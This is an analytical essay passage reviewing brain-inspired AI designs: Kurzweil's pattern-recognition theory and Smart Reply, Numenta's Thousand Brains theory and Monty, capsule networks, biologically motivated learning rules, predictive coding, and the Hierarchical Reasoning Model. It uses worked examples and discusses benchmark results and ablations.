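One of McGinn's two main objections in *The New York Review of Books* in March 2013 was that recognition belongs to perception, whereas the mind also reasons, imagines, intends, calculates, talks silently to itself and feels pain. Deciding to leave a party early, for example, is not an act of recognition.

Part of that list falls outside the theory, because Kurzweil was describing the neocortex and attributed basic drives to pleasure and fear centres in older parts of the brain. He could also answer that remembering and imagining reactivate the recognisers that perception uses. That answer is plausible for picturing an apple, but it does not explain how someone works through a problem with several constraints.

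Kurzweil's own design suggests that recognition isn't enough. To the hierarchy of recognisers he added a way to step through several lists at once, such as the constraints on a solution, to provide "the equivalent of structured thought". He also added a module that would search for solutions in unrelated fields and another that would look for contradictions among the system's ideas. Du Castel criticises these two modules as extra machinery in a theory that is supposed to need only one mechanism. Kurzweil can defend the search for contradictions, because he said that human brains have no such facility and that he was proposing an improvement. He can't defend the lists in the same way, since he thought people could handle about four lists at a time. Du Castel's own version would treat such operations as patterns of patterns and let the same units recognise input and produce actions, but he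 supported it with a prototype and diagrams, not with tests on data.

McGinn's other objection was that recognition requires someone who recognises. He said that describing neurons as reading, or as passing messages to one another, commits the homunculus fallacy by treating each neuron as a little person. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, the neuroscientist Joe Herbert replied that assemblies of neurons do recognise things, and that the brain generates the mind as wings enable flight. McGinn answered that the bird does the flying, and its wings only enable it to. He accepted calling the brain, or a telephone network, an information processor, as long as everyone understood that the information is only information to a conscious person.

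This objection has little force against the mechanism. We can replace "the unit recognises an E" with "the unit becomes active when its weighted input passes 0.9" without changing any prediction. The theory also avoids an endless series of little readers, because each level does a simpler job than the one above, down to units that only detect strokes. The objection has more force against the book's title, because showing that a machine can sort letters and words does not show that it has a mind that understands them.

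Another philosopher, Edward Feser, made a related point in *Kurzweil's Phantasms*, published in First Things. He asked whether the module for PEAR represents the fruit, the word, or shapes that merely look like the word, and argued that no chain of causes could settle the question. He would say the same of any physical system, so his argument is against materialism in general rather than hierarchical recognition in particular.

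Kurzweil answered doubts about machine understanding by arguing that if statistical analysis does not count as understanding, then humans have no understanding either. This assumes that the cortex does nothing more than statistical analysis, which his critics denied. He was still defending the underlying premise a decade later, writing in *A conversation on creating a mind* (2022) that brains and computers both process information, though brains use biochemistry and computers use electronics.

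### What the team at Google built

Kurzweil discussed a draft of the book with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, in July 2012. According to *Deep learning* (2013), he planned to start a company to develop his ideas, but it soon became obvious that the project needed data and computing power on Google's scale. He joined Google as a director of engineering that December.

His team's best-documented product is a version of Smart Reply, which suggests short replies to emails. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) described Google's earlier version in *Smart Reply*. It used LSTM networks to process an email and the possible replies word by word, and they reported that it assisted with 10% of mobile replies in Inbox, an email app. Kurzweil's team replaced the method for choosing replies and explicitly tied the new version to his theory. In *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*, Strope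 and Kurzweil (2017) described "hierarchies of modules", each able to learn, remember and recognise a sequential pattern. The technical paper, *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017), cites Kurzweil's book and states that the system adopts the hierarchical structure described there.

The network is simple. It looks up a list of 320 numbers for each word and short run of words in the email, then adds the lists. Three layers of ordinary units turn the sum into a vector, and a parallel set of layers does the same for each possible reply. A reply's score is the dot product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Since the replies come from a fixed collection, the system can calculate their vectors in advance.

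In training, the network receives a batch of emails with their real replies and learns to score each email's own reply above the others. If the real reply scores 2 and two others score 1 and 0, the network gives the real one a probability of e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 67%. Backpropagation then changes the weights to raise that probability. The team trained and tested the system on about 300 million pairs of emails and replies.

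| | Kurzweil's theory | Smart Reply, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Strokes, letters, words, ideas | Separate parts of an email, then their combination |
| Output of a unit | The name of a pattern, once the input passes a threshold | A number that varies continuously |
| Order | Sequences, modelled by Markov chains | Short runs of words, added together |
| Signals downward during recognition | Raise or lower thresholds | None |
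| Learning | One or two levels at a time | All levels together, from output errors |

Smart Reply's hierarchy had two levels. One sub-network handled the body of the email, another handled the subject line, and a final network combined their outputs. The system had no equivalent of the theory's progression from words to phrases to sentences, because it added up the whole body in one step. It was therefore an ordinary trained network whose overall layout loosely resembled the theory.

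The system worked well on real email. The table shows how often users clicked on a suggestion and how long the system took, both relative to the LSTM version.

| Version | Clicks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast search followed by a slower, more accurate one | 67% | 10% |
| With a preference for common replies | 88% | 10% |
| With better sampling of data and a sub-network for each part of the email | 104% | 10% |
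| With the fast search only | 104% | 2% |
| With a faster way to search the stored replies | 104% | 1% |

The preference for common replies added 21 percentage points and came from a separate language model that had nothing to do with the cortex. The layered structure was introduced in the same step as the better data, so nobody can tell how much of the next 16 points it contributed. Henderson and colleagues did not report a proper ablation, which would train a network on the same improved data but give it all parts of the email at once. They cited earlier work by the same group in which a sub-network for each input sped up learning, but that is an engineering reason for the structure and doesn't depend on how the cortex works.

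The theory may still have influenced the design. Henderson and colleagues argued that a hierarchy could capture long-range relationships, so they didn't need the slow LSTM. But they compared their scoring method to a 2013 system that matched search queries to documents in much the same way, so they could have arrived at that method without the theory. In 2018 the group released two versions of the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns sentences into vectors. One averaged the vectors of words and word pairs, then passed the result through ordinary neural network layers. The other, which was generally more accurate, used the Transformer, a network that Google researchers had designed for machine translation.

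## The Thousand Brains theory and Monty, 2017 to 2026

While Kurzweil's team was moving to ordinary trained networks, Hawkins was rebuilding his theory around movement. Numenta's earlier models predicted the next input from the inputs before it. This works for a melody, but what a fingertip feels next on a mug depends on where the finger goes. So in their 2017 paper on columns in the neocortex, Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui gave each column a second signal, the location of its sensor on the object. The column stores each feature with its location, so it can model a whole mug from fingertip-sized patches. The locations are coordinates in a reference frame attached to the mug, so they stay the same when someone moves it.

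The theory reuses the cell model of second-generation HTM, but the location now puts cells into the predictive state, where the previous input did before. An unpredicted feature still causes bursting. The 2017 simulations supplied the location directly. In 2019, Hawkins and his co-workers proposed that it might come from cells in layer 6 of every column that resemble grid cells. These cells would track where a sensor is on an object, much as grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, track where an animal is in its surroundings.

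Many columns sense the same mug at once, and each has its own model of it, hence the name "Thousand Brains". Columns that sense different parts of the mug vote by exchanging their candidate objects through long-range connections, which leaves only the objects that fit what all the columns have sensed. A whole hand may therefore identify the mug in a single grasp, while one finger may need several touches.

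### What remains of the hierarchy

If one column can recognise a mug, the cortex doesn't need a hierarchy of areas to do it. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025), in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, argue that the cortex is wired as a heterarchy, a mixture of hierarchical and non-hierarchical connections. The second visual area receives signals from the eye through the thalamus as well as from the first visual area. The primary areas for sight, hearing and touch connect directly to one another, and as far as anyone knows, every column sends signals to motor regions.

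They keep the hierarchical connections for a narrower purpose, learning how objects combine into larger objects. When someone sees a familiar logo on a familiar mug, a column in the lower area recognises the logo while a column in the higher area recognises the mug. The lower column sends up the logo's identity, and the higher column sends down where on the logo the eye should now be looking. The columns store this link separately for each location, because a single position, angle and size could not describe a logo that bends in the middle. Two areas can represent many levels of composition by shifting attention, for example from a dog and its head to the head and its eye.

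This departs sharply from the memory-prediction theory, in which lower areas handled fragments and only higher ones could represent a whole tune or object. Second-generation HTM had kept hierarchy as a principle, but Hawkins and his co-authors now write that learning useful representations does not require a deep hierarchy. One part of the old theory remains, since the identity that the lower column sends up is much like the "name" for a tune.

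There is little evidence that early visual areas represent whole objects. Researchers have decoded complex objects from activity in these areas, but they often attribute this to feedback from higher areas. Hawkins and colleagues point to "border ownership" cells, whose response to an edge depends on which side of it the object lies. These cells respond too quickly for feedback to be the whole explanation, but knowing which side of an edge belongs to an object is much less than recognising a mug. Yamins and colleagues' comparison of layered networks with neurons gives the classic hierarchy quantitative support, while the new theory has no comparable fit to recordings.

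The paper also proposes a new role for the thalamus. When a reader tilts their head, the letters rotate on the retina, but the stored models of letters do not. Hawkins and colleagues propose that cells in the thalamus undo the rotation by connecting to several cells in the retina and passing on the signal from one at a time. In support, they cite a 1999 experiment in which some cells in the monkey's primary visual cortex kept their response to an edge when the researchers tilted the animal. Hawkins and colleagues have no detailed proposal for how the thalamus would calculate the angle between a logo and its mug.

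### How Monty recognises a mug

Monty, named after Mountcastle, is the project's software version of the theory. It contains no simulated neurons. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, describe three kinds of component:

- A sensor module looks at a small patch of a surface. It reports the patch's location in space and its orientation, meaning the direction the surface faces and the directions in which it curves most and least. It can add the colour and the amount of curvature.
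- A learning module, the counterpart of a cortical column, stores these reports as points in a reference frame, one frame for each object.
- A motor system moves the sensor.

During training, Monty receives the object's name and rotation. It rotates each report into the object's own coordinates and stores it after a single exposure, without an error signal. Leadholm and colleagues describe this as the simplest form of Hebbian learning, though it is also just storing a point in a table.

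To recognise an object, the learning module keeps thousands of hypotheses. Each consists of an object, a rotation, a location on the object and an evidence score. The first patch already narrows down the rotation. If the stored patch faces 20 degrees and the sensed one faces 70 degrees, the object must have turned by 50 degrees, even if Monty has never seen it at that angle. After every movement v of the sensor, each hypothesis with rotation R gets a new location:

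new location = old location + R⁻¹ · v

The module then compares what it senses with what it has stored near that location. A matching orientation raises the evidence and a wrong one lowers it. A matching colour can also raise it, but a wrong colour can't lower it.

Suppose Monty knows a red mug and a red bowl, and the object in front of it is the mug with its handle on the right. The mug is 10 cm tall with a radius of 4 cm, and its handle reaches 7 cm from the centre. The bowl is half a sphere with a radius of 7 cm. For simplicity, a hypothesis gains 1 for a matching orientation and 0.5 for a matching colour, and loses 1 if nothing is stored within 1 cm of its location. The table tracks three hypotheses. Coordinates are in centimetres along the object's own axes, with height last, and the number after the colon is the total evidence.

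| What the sensor finds | Mug, handle on the right | Mug, handle on the left | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front wall, near the top | (0, −4, 8): 1.5 | (0, 4, 8): 1.5 | (0, −6.9, 6): 1.5 |
| Wall, 5 cm lower | (0, −4, 3): 3.0 | (0, 4, 3): 3.0 | (0, −6.9, 1): 0.5 |
| Handle | (7, 0, 5): 4.5 | (−7, 0, 5): 2.0 | (7, −2.9, 3): −0.5 |

The first patch fits all three. The second, 5 cm below it, is also upright red wall. The bowl has upright red wall too, but 5 cm below the first patch it has already curved inwards, and its nearest stored point is about 2 cm away. A system that stored features without their positions would have learned nothing from this step.

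The last movement goes 7 cm to the right, 4 cm back and 2 cm up. In the second hypothesis the mug is rotated by 180 degrees, so the same movement ends on the other side of the mug, where there is only air. The correct hypothesis is now ahead by 2.5. Monty stops when one hypothesis is ahead of all others by a set margin, or after a maximum number of steps, such as 500.

If the object were a plain cup, the two rotations would stay tied no matter how long the sensor explored it. When a tie lasts for several steps and involves only one object, Monty reports that the object is symmetrical.

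Voting uses the same arithmetic. Suppose a second sensor is already on the handle while the first is on the lower wall. The first module shifts each of its hypotheses by the distance between the sensors and sends them to the second. The "handle on the right" hypothesis places the second sensor on a handle, which matches what it detects, while "handle on the left" places it in mid-air, which doesn't. Two sensors can therefore get this information without moving, whereas a single sensor would have to move.

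Monty can also choose its movements. It lines up the stored models for its two best hypotheses and picks the point on the leading hypothesis's model that is furthest from the other model. If the leading hypothesis is a mug and the other is a soup can, that point is on the handle.

### The test on 77 household objects

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 objects from the YCB dataset, a standard collection for robotics that includes tools, food packages and crockery. Monty learned each object from 14 rotations, corresponding to the faces and corners of a cube. Guessing would give 1.3% accuracy.

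| Test condition | Correct object | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rotations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Learned rotations, with sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations, with noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New rotations, with noise, every object blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The noise included random errors in location with a standard deviation of 2 mm. Monty had not trained with noise or changed colours, so the results show tolerance to both. Monty also relied on colour more than one might expect, since its designers describe it as emphasising shape. Turning everything blue more than doubled the share of wrong answers, from 11.9% to 26.9%. People would find some of the objects, such as boxes of similar size, hard to tell apart without their colours.

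All of this happened in a simulator. The objects appeared one at a time, and the camera measured depth perfectly unless the researchers added noise. When Monty selected a point to inspect, the simulator moved the sensor straight there, whereas a robot would have to find a path around the object.

Some of the experiments work as ablations. With a sensor that moves along the surface like a finger, choosing movements by comparing hypotheses raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and reduced the median number of steps from 30 to 28. Adding more sensors and learning modules that vote greatly reduced the number of steps but left accuracy about the same. Most of Monty's accuracy must therefore come from matching features to locations in a reference frame. Leadholm and colleagues did not test a version without reference frames, so how much they contribute is unknown, though the mug and bowl make a large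 contribution plausible.

This part came less clearly from the brain. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that Monty's hypotheses resemble a particle filter, a method robots use to work out where they are on a map. Roboticists had already treated object recognition as a localisation problem in 2011 and 2014. Hawkins did reach the idea through neuroscience, and he applies it much more widely, to concepts such as democracy as well as to objects such as mugs. But an engineer could have built something like Monty from the robotics literature alone.

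### The comparison with vision transformers

The same study compares Monty with vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and learn by backpropagation how the patches should influence one another. The transformers received colour-and-depth images of whole objects at the 14 rotations Monty had learned from. To make the comparison fairer, Monty was tested without noise, had to stay at a single viewpoint and could not choose its movements.

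After one view of each object, Monty correctly identified about 50% of objects at new rotations, compared with about 30% for a transformer trained from scratch. After eight views, Monty reached 88%, well ahead of the same transformer. A transformer pretrained on 14 million photographs matched Monty at identifying objects but was much worse at estimating their rotation. Monty's mean rotation error was still 46 degrees after eight views.

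Monty's developers ran this comparison and put considerable effort into tuning the transformers, but two of their choices favoured Monty. They did not give the transformers altered copies of the training images, a normal remedy when images are scarce, because they wanted both systems to have the same data. They also gave Monty a program that turns depth readings into locations and surface directions. The pre-trained transformer had not been trained on depth data before, and its depth channel started with the average of its colour weights. The study doesn't include a conventional method for matching three-dimensional shapes, which would have been a closer competitor.

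In the test of continual learning, the systems learned the 77 objects one after another and had to recognise all those learned so far. Monty's accuracy declined only slightly, while the pre-trained transformer rapidly forgot earlier objects. This is a practical advantage, but Monty gets it by storing each object separately, so later learning does not change what is stored. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which keeps its examples, has the same advantage. Leadholm and colleagues reply that Monty needs only about 4 million stored numbers for all 77 objects, compared with the transformer's 86 million. That answers the concern that Monty's memory is large, but it does not show that reference frames prevent forgetting.

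The most striking claim concerns computation. Monty needed about 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations for learning than the pre-trained transformer. Nearly all of the transformer's total comes from its earlier training, which Leadholm and colleagues estimated as 90 passes through 14 million images, or 1.26 billion image presentations. Adapting it to the household objects took 25 passes through 1,078 images, or about 27,000. Anyone can download a pre-trained network and pay only the second cost, and on that basis Monty's advantage falls to about 11,000. The transformer trained from scratch needed 75 passes, which works out at about 34,000 times Monty's computation. (The paper prints this figure as "34,0000".)

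Even 11,000 is a very large reduction in operations, but it doesn't measure time or electricity, and it leaves out the operations needed to run the simulator. Monty also compared well on the computation needed to recognise an object, but that computation grows in proportion to the number of objects it has learned. With 77,000 objects instead of 77, it would need about a thousand times as much unless the designers find a way to share parts between models.

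### What outsiders have done with Monty

Few outsiders have tested Monty, and none of them repeated the household-object study. In *Why is Monty showing poor rotation robustness in Omniglot tests*, an undergraduate named Park tried it on rotated handwritten characters. In one run he used 25 Korean characters, each turned by a different multiple of 15 degrees, and Monty recognised eight. Viviane Clay of the Thousand Brains Project pointed out that his settings made Monty try only rotations in steps of 45 degrees. The results fit that explanation fairly well, since Monty recognised six of the nine characters at multiples of 45 degrees and only two of the other sixteen. It still failed at 90 and 270 degrees, and Park suspected that rotating such thin strokes had damaged the images. Because each angle was tested with a different character, the results can't show whether a failure was due to the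 angle or the character.

*Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (Goria, 2026) extended Monty to moving objects. Goria simulated four boxes that looked and felt identical but had different weights hidden inside. The hidden weight affects how a box tumbles when thrown. Goria gave Monty the equations for the motion of rigid bodies and let each hypothesis gain or lose evidence according to how well it predicted the flight. After a few throws, the system could identify the box, more reliably than when a separate program handled the motion. The work shows that someone outside the project can add a new kind of evidence to Monty without changing how it recognises objects at rest. The equations came from textbook physics rather than neuroscience, and the tests were again in simulation.

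### Numenta's sparse networks

Numenta meanwhile applied sparsity, one of its older ideas, to conventional deep learning. In 2019 Subutai Ahmad and Luiz Scheinkman described networks in which most weights are zero and only the most active units in each layer pass on their values. The networks boost units that are rarely among the most active, as HTM's spatial pooler does, but they learn by backpropagation. On MNIST and a collection of spoken command words, they were about as accurate as ordinary networks and more robust to noise.

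Sparsity should also save time. If 5% of the weights and 10% of the units are non-zero, only 0.5% of the multiplications involve two non-zero numbers. Ordinary processors gain little from this, because they are built for full blocks of numbers and lose time finding the non-zero ones. Kevin Hunter, Lawrence Spracklen and Ahmad described a way around this problem in *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One* (2021). They train several sparse filters whose non-zero weights fall in different positions, then pack them into one full block. Five filters that each use a different fifth of the positions fit into the space of one.

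On a programmable chip, their network for spoken commands processed about 100 times as many words per second as the ordinary version. A single copy of the network was over 30 times as fast, and the rest of the gain came from fitting more copies onto the chip. In 2023 Numenta and Intel announced a 123-fold increase for the language network BERT-Large. But they compared Numenta's version on a new Intel processor with a standard version on an older AMD one, so the figure reflects better hardware as well as sparsity.

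Intel is not an independent check, because it sells the processor, and no outside replication of either figure seems to have appeared. The link to the brain is also weak. Engineers had been removing unneeded weights since the late 1980s, when LeCun's group pruned its zip-code network, and the packing trick solves a problem that only computers have. Numenta sold a faster version of the technology that Hawkins's theory was meant to replace.

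### The non-profit and its goals for 2026

Numenta announced the Thousand Brains Project in 2024, and it became a separate non-profit in 2025. The Gates Foundation, a South Korean government programme and Numenta have supported its research. Its code is free for anyone to use. The 2025 results listed in the project's video review, *2026/01* (2026), include two papers, a robot hackathon and Monty's first movement of a sensor in the real world.

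In the Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12* (2025), Hawkins set out three goals for 2026: a larger community, a platform that others can build on, and new capabilities. The January review added a "Solutions Incubator" to encourage outsiders to build demonstrations and applications.

In the first quarter, the team made the most progress on the platform. The Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026) reports 197 merged code changes, simpler configuration, and a working prototype that connects Monty to MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used in robotics. The team also published 42 videos and drew up a strategy for the community, and it finished preparing its medical ultrasound code for others to use.

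The team added new capabilities more slowly. It completed a research prototype of a sensor module for flat images and added "burst sampling" to Monty. Goria explains that burst sampling makes Monty generate new hypotheses when even the best one stops gaining evidence, for instance because the object has changed. It is the counterpart of bursting in HTM. The quarterly summary gives no test scores for these additions.

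The theory's two most important gaps are change over time and composition, which is the only role the theory leaves for hierarchy. The Thousand Brains Project's documentation page *Object Behaviors* describes the theory as currently covering static structure and outlines an extension to things like staplers, which open and close. The team reported improvements to its compositional models in the first quarter, and in another video labelled *2026/01* (2026) it debated whether to publish a paper on them or spend the time on development. When Hawkins and colleagues revised their theoretical paper in August 2026, they still listed learning compositional objects among the ideas not yet tested in a computational model.

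## Other brain-inspired designs tested by scale and by ablation, 2017 to 2026

Three other brain-inspired ideas from the same period have faced harder tests than Monty. Researchers tried them on much larger datasets, replaced the brain-inspired part with an ordinary component, or did both.

### Capsule networks

A convolutional network recognizes shifted objects well but has no similar built-in way to handle rotation, stretching or changes of size. Covering every combination of ten rotations, ten stretches and ten sizes would take 1,000 copies of each detector. The alternative is to increase the number of labelled training examples by a similar factor.

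Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, replaced single units with capsules, small groups of units whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that a part or object is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and slant. If the viewpoint changes, the direction should change while the length stays the same. The link to the brain came mostly from psychology. Hinton had argued in 1979 that people perceive a complex object as a tree of parts, and the capsule network was supposed to build such a tree for each image.

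Each capsule multiplies its vector by a learned matrix to predict the vector of every capsule in the layer above. If several parts predict the same pose for the same object, the object is probably there. The network finds these matches with a procedure called "routing by agreement".

Suppose the network has detected a loop and a stem and has to choose between a 9 and a 6. The direction of a digit's vector represents its tilt, with (1, 0) for upright, (0, 1) for a quarter turn to the left and (0, −1) for a quarter turn to the right. If the digit is a 9, both parts are in the right place for an upright 9, so both predict (1, 0). If it is a 6, the loop predicts (0, 1) and the stem predicts (0, −1), which cannot both be true.

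At first, each part sends half of its output to each digit. The total for the 9 is (1, 0). The total for the 6 is (0, 0), because its two predictions cancel. A "squashing" function turns a total of length n into an output of length n²/(1 + n²), which keeps every output below 1. The 9 therefore has an output of length 0.5, and the 6 has an output of length 0.

The network then calculates the dot product of each part's prediction with each digit's output and adds the result to a running score. The scores are now 0.5 for the 9 and 0 for the 6. Each part divides its output again in proportion to e raised to the score, so the 9 gets e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 1), or 62%.

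| Round | Share each part sends to the 9 | Output of the 9 | Output of the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.61 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.69 | 0 |

The network repeats this procedure for every image, while backpropagation sets the matrices during training.

On MNIST, the capsule network had an error rate of 0.25%, against 0.39% for a convolutional network with about four times as many parameters. The margin was wider on pairs of heavily overlapping digits, at 5.2% against 8.1%. Sabour and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on shifted digits and tested them on rotated, sheared and resized digits. The capsule network got 79% right and the convolutional network 66%.

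The paper includes a partial ablation, since with only one round each part divides its output equally and no routing takes place. Using three rounds instead of one lowered the error on overlapping digits from 7.5% to 5.2%. On single digits, the error fell only from 0.29% to 0.25%, or four images in 10,000, and this gain disappeared without an extra training task, redrawing the digit from its capsule. Routing therefore helped with overlapping digits but contributed little to the MNIST result.

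Capsule networks did worse on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, seven capsule networks combined had an error of 10.6%. Sabour and colleagues noted that convolutional networks had done about as well when first applied to this dataset. They explained that a capsule network is meant to account for everything in an image, and the backgrounds in CIFAR-10 vary too much for a network of reasonable size to model.

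Six years later, capsule networks still trailed convolutional networks. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) report in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* that the best capsule network on ImageNet was correct on its first guess 60% of the time, compared with 90% for the best convolutional network. The capsule network was a later variant, and nobody had shown that the original design worked on ImageNet.

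Mitterreiter and colleagues trained 121 versions of the original design to find out why. In a working tree of parts, a capsule for a loop would send its output to the capsule for a 9 in one image and to the capsule for a 6 in another. In a network with 16 capsules in each of its first four layers, they found that capsules in the second and third layers effectively used fewer than two of their 16 possible targets across the whole dataset. The routes barely changed from image to image, and they varied even less on CIFAR-10.

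Many capsules also stopped responding to anything. In the same network, 63% of those in the fourth layer were "dead", and the figure reached 84% in other versions. Backpropagation causes this because it scales the correction to a capsule's outgoing weight by the capsule's output, and scales the error signal that reaches the capsule by that weight. If both the output and the weight have fallen to 0.01, each correction is a hundredth of its size at a value of 1, so neither can recover. HTM's spatial pooler boosts minicolumns that rarely win, but the capsule network has no comparable mechanism.

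The most damaging result came from an ablation in which Mitterreiter and colleagues replaced routing by agreement with fixed, equal connections, and accuracy went up. They also found that the lengths of the capsules' vectors changed with the viewpoint, although the design requires them to stay the same. In 2020, Gu and Tresp had found that removing the routing made capsule networks more robust to distorted images. The original network's 13-point advantage on distorted digits was therefore probably not due to routing.

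Mitterreiter and colleagues used different early layers and a slightly different squashing function from the 2017 network, and they did not test the many later variants. They expect variants that divide outputs in the same way to have similar problems. Their results are strong evidence against this method of building a tree of parts, but they do not show that a tree of parts is useless for vision.

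### Learning rules that avoid backpropagation

Capsule networks borrowed an idea about perception but still learned by backpropagation. Other researchers kept ordinary layered networks and changed the learning rule to try to solve two problems that make backpropagation implausible in a brain. The error signal has to return through connections with the same strengths as the forward ones and travel separately from the neurons' normal activity.

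Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues tested two families of alternatives to backpropagation in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018). One of them, feedback alignment, sends the error back through fixed random weights. Under certain conditions, the forward weights adapt to the random ones until the error signal becomes useful. Feedback alignment removes only backpropagation's requirement that feedback connections match the forward ones in strength.

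Target propagation addresses both problems. It gives each layer a target activity instead of an error, and a separate set of backward connections learns to undo what the forward connections do. In the version called difference target propagation, the target for a layer is

target = h + g(target above) − g(activity above)

where h is the layer's present activity and g is the learned backward step. Suppose a unit's activity is 4. The backward step should recover 4 from the activity above but gives 3.8, because it is imperfect. From the target above it gives 3.3. The unit's new target is 4 + 3.3 − 3.8, or 3.5, so the error in the backward step largely cancels. Each layer then learns to produce its own target, using only local information. The original method still relied on backpropagation for the target just below the output. Bartunov and colleagues added a simplified version that does not.

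They also dropped weight sharing, because it is biologically implausible, but kept the small receptive fields. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, some of the alternatives came close to backpropagation. ImageNet was very different:

| Learning rule | Wrong on first guess | Right answer not in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, with weight sharing | 63.9% | 40.2% |
| Backpropagation, without weight sharing | 71.4% | 49.1% |
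| Feedback alignment | 93.1% | 82.5% |
| Difference target propagation | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| Simplified version | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| Guessing | 99.9% | 99.5% |

Bartunov and colleagues chose the networks to suit difference target propagation and then searched for good settings for each rule separately, so the comparison was not biased towards backpropagation. They cautioned that deeper networks may need more careful tuning, and that engineers had spent years adapting network designs to backpropagation. All the scores, including those for backpropagation, are poor by ImageNet standards. AlexNet's top-five error had been 15.3% six years earlier.

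The first two rows are also an ablation of weight sharing. Removing it raised the top-five error by nine points. The network without it still learned far more than any network with a brain-inspired rule, so the learning rule mattered much more than weight sharing on this test.

### Predictive coding reaches ImageNet

Predictive coding, which Bartunov and colleagues did not test, has since done much better. In its usual form for classification, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network adjusts its activity to reduce the total of the squared errors:

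E = ½ Σ (activity of layer k − prediction from layer k−1)²

These predictions run from the image towards the answer, whereas those in the neuroscience theory by Bastos and colleagues run from higher brain areas to lower ones. The design therefore matches the brain less closely than its name suggests.

Predictive coding can be applied to the chain of two connections used earlier to explain backpropagation. The input is 2, the weights are 0.5 and 3, and the output is 3 when the right answer is 2. The standard form of predictive coding fixes the output at 2 and lets the middle unit settle from 1 to 0.7, where the total squared error is smallest. The middle unit is then 0.3 below the value predicted from the input, and the output is 0.1 below the 2.1 predicted from the middle unit. Each weight changes in proportion to the error at its upper end times the activity at its lower end. This gives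 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for the first weight and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for the second, a ratio of about 8.6.

Backpropagation gave a ratio of 6. Predictive coding gives almost the same ratio if the network nudges the output only slightly towards 2, because the middle unit then hardly moves from 1. In this form, predictive coding produces backpropagation's corrections by letting the units' activity settle. This answers the objection about separate error signals, since the error changes the units' own activity, but the connection strengths still have to match. The middle unit's error is three times the output's because the second weight is 3, so the returning signal has to pass through a connection of that strength.

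The errors tend to fade as they pass down through many layers, which for years limited the method to small tasks. In 2024, Pinchetti and colleagues reached a top-five error of 33.75% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small images in 200 categories. Qi, Forasassi and colleagues confirmed in *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) that standard predictive coding did badly in deeper networks. By strengthening the fading signals and changing when the weights are updated, they matched backpropagation on several smaller datasets and lowered the error on Tiny ImageNet to 20.7%. The thesis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reports networks of more than 100 layers, though only on simple tasks.

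The method reached the full ImageNet dataset in June 2026. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a ten-layer convolutional network to a top-five error of 13.23%, compared with 12.20% for the same network trained by backpropagation. Both versions beat AlexNet. The comparison with backpropagation was fairer than many because the researchers tuned the settings common to both methods before those specific to predictive coding.

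Much of the progress came from nudging the output slightly instead of fixing it. The two methods gave similar results on a dataset with 100 categories, but nudging was clearly better on a shrunken version of ImageNet when combined with a suitable measure of error. The difference did not show on small datasets, and the same was true of the rules tested in 2018.

The best version settles twice for each image, once with the output nudged towards the right answer and once with it nudged away, and compares the two states. It is hard to argue that neurons do this. A more plausible version, which settles only once in a direction chosen at random, had an error of 14.02%, less than a percentage point higher. Both versions share weights across the image, which Bartunov and colleagues had deliberately avoided.

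The result shows that a network can learn to classify photographs without a separate backward pass for errors. It gives engineers no reason to switch from backpropagation, because the error rate is slightly higher and each training step takes about as many rounds of settling as the network has layers. Kerjan and colleagues, who worked at Rain AI, hoped such methods would suit new kinds of analogue chips, but they consider it unclear whether predictive coding could run efficiently on them.

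### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, HRM, based on the idea that higher brain areas work slowly and guide faster processing in lower ones. Most of the team worked at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. HRM is unrelated to Numenta's HTM and attracted far more attention.

The model has two recurrent modules, meaning networks that feed their own output back in as input. Both are small transformers with the same structure. The low-level module updates its state several times while the high-level state stays fixed:

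new low state = L(old low state, high state, puzzle)

The high-level module then updates once, using the result:

new high state = H(old high state, low state)

In the experiments, the model ran two fast updates followed by a slow one, did this twice, and produced an answer from the high-level state. An outer loop then repeated the whole procedure up to 16 times, starting each time from the states the previous run had reached. During training, the model received a correction after every repetition and also learned when to stop.

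During training, errors were sent back only through the last update of each module. This saved memory, and Wang and colleagues argued that it was more biologically plausible than sending errors back through every step.

HRM's best-known result was on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each task shows two or three examples of a grid and its transformed version, and the solver has two attempts to apply the same rule to a new grid. With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training tasks, HRM solved 40.3% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger language model, had scored 34.5%. The paper also claims nearly perfect accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles after training on about 3.8 million puzzles. With 1,000 training puzzles, accuracy was 55%.

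Wang and colleagues compared the model's activity with recordings from mice as well. They used the participation ratio, which measures how many directions a set of activity patterns varies in:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

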